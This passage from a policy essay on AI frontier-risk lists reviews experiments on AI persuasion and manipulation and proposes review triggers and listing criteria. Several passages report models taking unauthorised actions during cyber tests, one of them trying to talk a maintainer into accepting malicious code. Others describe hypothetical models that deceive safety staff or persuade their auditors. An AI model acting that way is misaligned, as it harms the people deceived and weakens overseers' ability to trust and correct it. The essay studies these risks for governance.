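None of these assignments includes deciding what OpenAI tracks. Transluce's is the closest to persuasion, because the tests it will review cover manipulation. But those tests measure whether a model manipulates people of its own accord, and a model can pass them and still be very useful to someone running a propaganda campaign.

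The terms also differ from IARC's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which is a point in its favour. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

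NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and was glad the pilot existed. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

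Transluce's findings could affect the list by one indirect route. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive them in full and unredacted, and it also sees material changes to the governance framework. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss an important kind of behaviour, the finding could therefore reach people with some influence over the categories, though they are not obliged to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilots began that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

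A developer could fix much of this by asking a small outside panel, working under IARC's conflict-of-interest rules, to grade the evidence for each nominated capability. The panel would see confidential material but publish its grade and any dissent. The company's leadership would still decide, but would have to explain in writing any decision that departed from the grade. The nominator could ask the board committee to reconsider. The panel would be hard to fill because many people with the right expertise own shares in a developer or depend on one for access. Some of them would have to serve as invited specialists, without a vote.

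### What should trigger a review

The simplest trigger for a review is a fixed date. The interval between reviews matters because, when a danger appears at a random moment, the next review is on average half an interval away. Suppose the review then takes 90 days, the deadline proposed earlier for nominations.

| Interval between reviews | Average time from danger to decision | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
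| Five years, like IARC's priority lists | 33 months | 63 months |
| One year, as OpenAI and Google promise | 9 months | 15 months |
| Six months | 6 months | 9 months |

A rise as fast as the one in OpenAI's cyber capabilities could easily begin and end between yearly reviews. Reviewing the list every six months seems about right for AI, and it would change little for Google, whose last interval was seven months. OpenAI already decides every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. Much more frequent reviews would leave evaluators little time to produce new evidence.

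Even six months is too slow for some dangers, so events should trigger reviews as well.

A new class of model should be one trigger for reviewing the list. "New class" needs a definition, or a developer can call its latest model an ordinary update. Google already checks whether a new version has "meaningful new capabilities" when deciding whether to repeat its safety tests, and the same check could prompt a review of the list. A simpler test is whether a model has reached a threshold in any listed category for the first time. Astra would have triggered a review on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical. The review should cover the whole list, since a model that has suddenly improved at one thing may have improved at others that nobody is testing.

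A serious incident should prompt developers to review their lists, wherever it happens. OpenAI says it may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry in its yearly assessment, but waiting for that assessment could delay a review by most of a year. The Hugging Face break-in was a reason for every developer with similar models to re-examine its list, and Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. To avoid constant reviews over minor events, the trigger could be limited to harm or unauthorised action that no listed category covers, or that a developer's threat model had treated as unlikely.

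The last trigger is a major study, which IARC also uses to justify reopening a classification. For AI, a study should count as major if it could change the evidence grade of a capability, which a new benchmark score usually could not. A large randomised trial would qualify if it found that a model gave novices real help with a step that earlier trials had found too hard for them. A trial that failed to repeat the result behind an existing entry would also qualify, since reviews should be able to shorten the list too.

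Someone other than the developer has to be able to call these reviews, or the developer could put off starting them, as the EPA did with 1-bromopropane. The outside panel could decide within perhaps two weeks whether an event qualifies. Reviews of a single event could be short. Most would probably leave the list unchanged, and a page explaining why would then be enough.

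## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Far more people have taken part in trials of AI persuasion than in trials of AI help with biological weapons. The largest persuasion study had 76,977 participants. But these studies measure different outcomes: whether people change their opinions, whether they act differently, whether a model can deceive them, and whether anyone comes to harm. The evidence is strongest for changes in opinion, and no experiment has tested whether AI persuasion causes severe harm.

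### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

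The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
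| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

A reward model here is a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sends that reply. Using one made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This matters for exposure because anyone can download Llama and run it unmonitored. Tailoring arguments to individuals, one of the most common fears about AI persuasion, made little difference.

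*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were texting a person or an AI. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions on British policy by about 13 points. Random members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, had spent about eight paid hours preparing, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

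AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Real campaigns have no reason to slow down their chatbots, but AI's lead might be smaller in speech or in short social media posts, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once.

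Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In both studies, people sat down specifically to discuss a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

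Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 1,000 people, and an effect of 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

The experiment doesn't show that people are good at resisting hidden arguments, because the chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject and may have had few opportunities. But a real chatbot with a hidden political agenda would face the same limit, so the experiment is a better guide to that danger than a survey in which everyone has to discuss the issue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports clear persuasion when a model was instructed to argue for a side, but no detectable effect from ordinary informational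 conversations.

### Changing behaviour

People who change their answer on a survey may not act on their new opinion. To measure action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Participants who talked to a persuasive AI for about seven minutes were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who chatted about something neutral. In a second experiment, the difference was 19.7 points. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

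AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the last of the four experiments comparing AI with experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was still detectable.

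These experiments show that AI can change real behaviour, at least when the action requires little sacrifice. Signing a petition takes little time, and participants had only just received the money they gave away. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can as easily persuade someone to refuse a vaccine or hand over their savings.

The petition experiments also suggest that a developer that tests only whether a model changes opinions could underestimate a model that is good at getting people to act. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling a model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link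 between changing opinions and getting signatures.

The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This could matter for severe harm because someone trying to start a riot has more use for people who are already angry than for converted opponents.

### Deceiving people

In the 2025 study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinions by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

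The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and those claims become less accurate as the models add more. However, the later study with debaters and canvassers found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that participants were very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

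A false claim can be an honest mistake, so these results are only indirect evidence about deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model, which was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward.

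Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the models' persuasive effect. This is encouraging evidence that the harm can be repaired, but the researchers knew whom to correct and about what, whereas victims of a real campaign might never see a correction.

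Covert persuasion also looks more dangerous when people are asking for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about choices such as which weight-loss medicine to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These AIs raised the odds that people would prefer such an option roughly five- to eightfold, but more than three-quarters of participants called them helpful.

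The contrast with the eight-week experiment probably arises because an adviser with a hidden aim is already part of the decision it is meant to influence, whereas a chatbot with a political agenda can pursue it only when politics comes up. A dishonest shopping or financial assistant may therefore be more effective than a dishonest political one, although participants in Sabour and Liu's study rated options in set scenarios and did not face the consequences.

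People may also fail to notice how much AI influences them. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that 86% of participants in one study followed advice from Anthropic's Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. People who don't realise that they relied on advice are unlikely to check it afterwards. Following advice is not evidence of deception, however, since the advice may be good.

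### Google's tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately from ordinary persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with a total of 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

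The researchers measured efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than after reading one-sided information cards. Propensity is how often the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or a false sense of urgency. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use these tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them.

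In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then invest a small bonus in their chosen strategy. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to invest the bonus.

In the health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements. The model with manipulative instructions reversed more beliefs than the cards did, but neither version of the model had a significant effect on behaviour. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The public policy results fell in between, as the model increased willingness to sign a petition but did not increase donations.

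In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's announcement of the studies, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The comparison between domains is imperfect because the information cards also differed. Those in the health studies looked like reviews from other people and were unusually persuasive, so they were harder for the model to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training. Even so, a developer should not assume that a weak result on supplements means a weak result on investments. It also should not assume that results from one country apply elsewhere, since participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

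How often a model used manipulative tactics was a poor guide to how persuasive it was. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the more manipulative version was no better at changing people's minds about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative sentences.

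Google used these methods when it placed Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold for manipulation. It is hard to know how far the model's score is from one that would indicate severe harm, because participants risked at most a few dollars and the published results do not establish what that score would be. Akbulut and colleagues also studied only direct conversations, not whether someone could use the model to produce propaganda for others to read.

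### Influence operations and election campaigns

People already use AI for influence outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the British government's AI testing body, cites reports from the past year of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. In one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model tried without permission to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This is worrying because persuasion was a step in a cyberattack that might have succeeded by changing one person's mind.

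There is much less evidence that influence operations reach or persuade many people. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that they mostly fail. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this judgement is not based on a measurement.

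The company reports are useful but biased, because they cover only operations the companies caught. A skilled operation that used a downloaded model and avoided obvious mistakes would probably not appear in them. The reports are therefore better evidence that clumsy operations fail than that all operations fail.

Campaigns used AI openly in the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number were texting voters with chatbots, which could hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign said only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

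Tadepalli takes the polling error as evidence that the advertisements did not work. This is weak evidence because many other things affect elections and polls, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The low reply rate is more informative because it shows where the persuasion failed: most voters never started a conversation.

### Why a laboratory effect does not decide an election

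A message persuades people only if they receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its cost estimates. Laboratory studies mostly measure acceptance, because participants are paid to attend to the message. Outside the laboratory, attention is scarce. A news feature in *Science*, as summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), reported that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

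Chen and colleagues found that AI had a fairly modest advantage over ordinary campaigning once they included the cost of reaching people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimate as $48 to $75 per voter persuaded with AI, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. A campaign using AI could therefore persuade about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters on the same budget, which would be valuable to the campaign but far from mass control of public opinion.

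Experiments with real candidates have also found effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that experiments in four countries often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. But moving someone several points along a scale does not necessarily change their vote, since a voter who goes from strongly to mildly opposing a candidate will probably still vote against her.

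The number of votes a campaign gains depends heavily on attention and timing. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% of them, or 17,000 people, reply. If it gains a net one vote for every 20 people who reply, it gains 850 votes. If the conversations take place a month before the election and only 40% of the effect lasts, about the same share as in the 2025 study, it gains 340. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes, so the campaign could have changed that result by texting people just before they voted, but not a month earlier.

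Competing messages could reduce the effect further. Most experiments present only one side, but real voters also hear from the opposing campaign, their friends and the news. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. It would not cancel out if only one side had access to the best models, or if the companies that build them chose which positions they argue for, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues raise in the study with debaters.

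Even a tiny effect could matter at scale. If someone secretly altered a chatbot with 100 million users and moved opinion on a policy by 1 percentage point, as in the eight-week experiment, a million people would change their answer. People already use a popular chatbot, so the low reply rates that limit campaign texts would not limit its influence. But the true effect might be close to zero, and the alteration would have to go unnoticed for weeks.

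The effect of AI persuasion on financial markets is harder to predict from these experiments. Google's participants moved imaginary money between two funds, but a panic requires many people to sell at about the same time, and professional investors may buy when prices fall. Persuading a few people who control large sums could do more damage than persuading thousands of small savers. None of these studies tested that, and the Google results are weak evidence of how a fund manager would respond.

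The same gap exists for every kind of severe harm. Researchers cannot ethically try to ruin people or provoke violence, so they measure small, safe changes and infer what larger ones might do. They have shown that AI can change opinions, prompt actions that take little effort and, when instructed, deceive people. The claim that these abilities could cause thousands of deaths, a stolen election or a financial crash is still an inference. It depends on assumptions about attention, opposition and scale, which these experiments mostly hold fixed.

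## The criteria put together and applied to persuasion

The table below lists the rules drawn from the chemical schemes in the order someone would need them when deciding on an entry. It is an original proposal that no developer or regulator has adopted. Rules that decide membership can keep a capability off the list, while rules that set the response affect only the tests and safeguards for listed capabilities.

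| Question | Rule | Chemical precedent | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The list is for severe harms that developers must prepare for before release | US emissions register, whose purpose helped a court decide which harms count | Membership |
| Hazard | A grade of Possible supports a provisional entry, and Probable or higher a full one | IARC's evidence grades | Membership |
| Severity | At least one threat model reaches a published bar | Stockholm Convention's test of whether harm warrants global action | Membership |
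| Uplift | Frontier AI adds materially to the harm, for an actor, scale and cost named in advance | None close | Membership |
| Exposure | Count everyone who could use the capability or be affected by it, including after a leak of the weights | Proposition 65 warnings | Response |
| Reversibility | Slow or repairable harms can have lighter safeguards | Asbestos | Response, unless people would notice in time to prevent most of the harm and could undo the rest |
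| Another regime | Other rules already control the same harm, even after a leak | Ozone rules that still covered MEK | Membership |
| Adding | Modest evidence is enough, and the decision has a deadline | Stockholm Convention's rule on scientific uncertainty | Membership |
| Keeping | Missing data can make an entry provisional but cannot take it off | Clean Air Act's "adequate data" test | Membership |
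| Removing | The developer publishes a reason, and evidence as strong as that for listing | Saccharin | Membership |
| Secrecy | If the harm is clearly severe and secrecy prevents grading, the entry is provisional | Novichok nerve agents | Membership |

The Clean Air Act also accounts for exposure by letting the EPA exempt a whole category of sources, such as one type of factory, while the pollutant stays on the list (text on GovInfo). For carcinogens, the agency must find that no source in the category causes a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million for the most exposed person. A developer could similarly keep manipulation on its list but exempt a chatbot that only tracks parcels.

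The same law generally bars the EPA from listing pollutants that already have national air quality standards, which is another precedent for leaving a harm to a different regime. If the agency knows too little to decide, it may use any of its powers to get the missing information.

Uplift has no close precedent in chemical regulation. Benzene from a factory is harmful whatever else people might have inhaled, but a model's help to an attacker matters only if the attacker could not have done as much without it.

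### What the entry should cover

An entry called "persuasion" would include doctors urging patients to stop smoking, so "harmful manipulation" is a better name. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person ends up worse off.

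A frontier risk list should focus on severe outcome harm. A chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about not donating £1 may cause process harm, but the developer's ordinary usage rules can deal with that. Tests for the persuasion entry should still measure persuasion in general, because a model that is good at changing minds with true claims can probably also change them with false ones.

### Threat model 1: mass political manipulation

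1. A government, campaign or company employee gets control of a persuasive model, either by downloading one or by secretly altering a popular chatbot.
2. The model gets millions of people into conversations about politics.
3. It moves many of them in the same direction.
4. The change lasts until they vote, and the other side does not cancel it out.
5. The votes change the result of an election, or the campaign sets off violence or an economic crisis.

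The second step is the weakest, because most people ignore campaign texts and chatbot users may seldom bring up politics. Kalla and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues add that account checks on messaging platforms can keep a persuasive model from reaching its targets.

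There is some evidence that people who have been persuaded may not spread the message themselves. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts after talking with an AI. AI that argued against a conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while AI that argued for one had little effect on them.

### Threat model 2: targeted manipulation of people in high-stakes positions

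1. An attacker, or a model acting alone, identifies someone whose decision could cause severe harm, such as a software maintainer, a bank executive or a military officer.
2. The model reaches this person as a trusted assistant or by posing as a colleague.
3. It gains the person's trust and controls what they learn.
4. The person makes the harmful decision.
5. Colleagues, procedures and technical checks fail to stop it.
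6. The decision causes severe harm.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical version of this inside an organisation that uses AI. A model could discredit safety objections when talking to executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers, and so contribute to an unsafe release.

The fifth step is the weakest here. Attackers have completed the first four without any known help from AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers, and then hid a back door in it. In March 2024 a developer named Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and found the back door before it spread widely. Organisations usually have more checks than a volunteer project, and none of the persuasion experiments discussed earlier tested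 whether AI could get a harmful decision past those checks.

### Grading the evidence

The earlier scheme has four evidence streams. For both threat models, each one comes out as limited.

**Recorded incidents.** Governments and other groups have used models in influence operations, with little sign that they changed many minds. For targeted manipulation, the UK AI Security Institute cites reports of state-linked workers using AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, including ten in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The attempt to persuade a software maintainer, described earlier, seems to come from the same test. These cases are smaller harms or serious attempts, so the evidence is limited.

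Many large controlled trials have found clear effects, but they provide only indirect evidence about the difficult steps in the threat models. Trials of political persuasion pay people to have the conversation, so they don't test whether people would choose to have it, which is the weakest step in the threat model for mass persuasion. Trials closer to the threat model for targeted persuasion use ordinary participants. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less effect. A bank executive would know more than these participants and would usually need someone else's approval.

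*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests models for seven kinds of severe risk, found newer reasoning models much better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier ones. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that a test without real people can't show whether manipulation works, because success depends on whether a person changes their mind.

**Threat models.** Both are coherent, but each depends on an important step that nobody has demonstrated.

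Limited evidence from incidents or trials is enough for a grade of Possible. A grade of Probable would require a sufficient threat model, which neither version of manipulation has.

### How severe could the harm be?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework, like California's law, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Two invented examples show how many people a manipulative chatbot would have to reach to meet each threshold.

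In the first case, a chatbot persuades 1% of its users to refuse a vaccine, and one in 1,000 of those who refuse dies as a result. In the second case, every user asks a chatbot where to invest $10,000, and it persuades 30% of them to choose a fund that costs an extra 1%, or $100, a year.

| Example | Average harm per user | Users needed for the lower bar | Users needed for the higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
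| Vaccine refusal | 0.00001 deaths | 5 million, for 50 deaths | 200 million, for 2,000 deaths |
| Worse investments | $30 a year | 33 million, for $1 billion | 6.7 billion, for $200 billion |

The vaccine example could meet both bars, since hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week. But that depends on a chatbot changing medical behaviour about as much as the eight-week experiment changed answers on economic policy, and nobody has shown that one can. The investment example could meet the lower bar within a year, but meeting the higher one would require more users than there are adults in the world.

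Both examples also involve adding up many small harms. OpenAI does this elsewhere in its framework, where the definition of autonomous replication includes illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, so refusing to add up the harms of manipulation would be inconsistent. It is less clear whether one secretly altered chatbot counts as a "single incident" under the lower bar.

Targeted manipulation needs to succeed with only one person in the right job. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 spread through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a US government estimate. If a model persuaded someone to approve a similar update, the damage could be ten times the lower bar but still far below the higher one. A military officer talked into a mistaken attack could cause thousands of deaths, but this scenario has the least supporting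 evidence.

It is harder to show that a stolen election meets either bar. It meets OpenAI's higher bar only if it leads to something else, such as a war or an economic collapse. The same is true of the lower bar if only deaths and financial losses count. OpenAI's governance framework leaves some room for other harms, because it says severe harm *includes* risks above those figures and names election interference as an example of manipulation. It does not specify how much interference would be severe.

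It would be better to add a third measure to the bar than to put a dollar value on an election. An assessor could estimate how much a government would waste under the wrong winner, but with budgets in the trillions, small changes in the assumptions would produce almost any answer. The third measure would be manipulation that changes the result of a national election or makes the true result impossible to establish. The EU's "equivalent concern" rule for chemicals is a precedent. Many people would consider a stolen national election at least as serious as $1 billion of damage, so it should count under the lower bar. The comparison with the higher bar is more debatable, and a developer should settle it before judging any capability.

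Manipulation can therefore plausibly meet the lower bar in several ways. It can meet the higher bar only with stronger assumptions, but OpenAI's criterion requires just a plausible threat model.

### Uplift, exposure and other rules

Frontier AI passes the uplift test for mass manipulation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. For targeted manipulation, the likely uplift is in scale, because a model could approach thousands of maintainers at once, whereas the XZ attacker spent years on one.

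Exposure is already very high and would be hard to reduce, but it affects only the response. A developer might set stricter rules for an assistant that advises officials than for one that helps with homework. Reversibility is mixed, because persuasive effects fade and corrections can work, but nobody can easily undo an election or a military attack.

Other regimes cover part of the danger. The EU AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, according to Akbulut and colleagues. A law could also require chatbots to disclose that they are trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues it tested, by at least an estimated 2 points. But in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was just as influential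 when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. A covert operation would also ignore a disclosure law. These rules are useful, but they don't control the same harm well enough to replace an entry on the list.

### Three positions on listing

Advocates of a full entry can argue that AI already outperforms expert persuaders, that models are improving, and that waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose of the list. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that "have never been realized". The usual alternative, having the developer monitor its users, fails if the developer is the manipulator. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with its own aims could persuade the people auditing it. Both dangers are reasons for outside scrutiny before release.

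The difficulty with a full entry for persuasion is that it needs a capability threshold for triggering safeguards, and nobody knows what score on a persuasion test would indicate severe harm. Google's exploratory level for manipulation does not specify one.

**A provisional category** would oblige the developer to improve the threat models, test each major model and publish the results, without blocking releases because of a score that may mean little. OpenAI already does something similar for part of the targeted threat. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", so OpenAI studies manipulation when a model uses it as a step in a cyberattack. A developer could leave difficult problems in a provisional category indefinitely, but setting a date for the next grading would reduce this risk.

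The case for leaving manipulation off the list, and relying on monitoring and law instead, is that the harm depends on how people use a model. The same skill can raise money for a charity, correct a conspiracy theory or mislead voters, and a test before release can't determine which will happen. If a company limited how persuasive its models could be, it might weaken good advice along with bad. It would also be making political judgements that courts and legislatures are better placed to make. There is also little sign of severe harm so far. Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should expect to see it working.

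This position is strongest for influence operations run through a company's own service, and weakest when the model is outside the company's control or the company itself alters it.

Supporters of all three positions can accept the same experiments but disagree about whether a test before release can predict severe real-world harm. If existing tests can, a full entry makes sense, because the developer can set a threshold. If better tests might, a provisional entry requires the developer to find out. If no test ever could, testing would cost money without helping anyone decide when to act, and monitoring and law would be better.

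Existing tests have not passed this check. Success at changing opinions did not reliably predict success at prompting action, and results varied by subject and country. A useful test may still be possible. Researchers could compare the most and least persuasive models from laboratory studies in everyday use. Chen and colleagues found clear differences between companies' models, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Laboratory scores would be more credible as a warning if those differences persisted over months of ordinary conversation, and the case for monitoring would be stronger if they disappeared.

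### The result for persuasion

Harmful manipulation should have a provisional entry on a hazard list. It meets the purpose, severity and uplift rules, and its evidence grade is Possible. With the illustrative values used earlier, the listing formula also supports a provisional entry if the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.5%, and a lower estimate would be hard to defend on this evidence. OpenAI should therefore have demoted persuasion instead of dropping it.

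Evidence about the weakest steps would change the result. For targeted manipulation, researchers could run a realistic exercise in which professionals make decisions with their usual colleagues and approval procedures. If AI got harmful decisions approved much more often than a skilled human did, and outside specialists found no other serious gap in the threat model, the grade would rise to Probable and justify a full entry. For mass manipulation, the equivalent evidence would be a field experiment showing that ordinary use of a chatbot changed people's behaviour substantially, and for long enough to affect a vote.

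To remove persuasion from the list, a developer would need to show that obstacles block both threat models and would still block them if the weights leaked. A series of failed influence operations would not be enough, since the next operation might use a better model.

Manipulation should stay off the risk list for now. The best evidence from everyday use shows a shift of about one percentage point, and nobody has a sound estimate for targeted attacks. That judgment could change quickly if investigators discovered that someone had secretly altered a widely used assistant, or if hospital records linked a chatbot's advice to many deaths. A list that counts every individual harm, such as the earlier example of patients who stop treatment, might already put persuasion near the top, but someone would first have to measure how often such harms occur.

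A list meant to give developers time to prepare should be based on the hazard result. The risk result would be more useful to a government agency deciding which current harms to spend money on.

### Nuclear weapons as a check

Criteria that suited only persuasion would produce strange results for other capabilities. Nuclear weapons are a good check because they are nearly the opposite case. Their severity is not in doubt, but there is very little public evidence about what AI adds.

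Help with building nuclear weapons easily satisfies the purpose and severity rules. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, which exceeds either threshold. Uplift is doubtful, because advice does not supply fissile material. Libya bought weapon designs and uranium enrichment equipment from the network of Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan but never built a bomb.

The evidence is weaker than for persuasion. No known nuclear incident involves a model's help, and there are no public trials. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests, but not what they could contribute if they complied. The threat model is limited because it assumes that better information would lead to a working weapon. The grade is therefore Unresolved, which would normally keep a capability off the list.

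The secrecy rule changes the result by giving nuclear weapons a provisional entry, because the harm is clearly severe and much of the evidence that could settle whether models provide uplift is classified. Reviewers with security clearance should then grade that evidence. If they found that a model removed a real obstacle for a group with modest resources, nuclear weapons would get a full entry.

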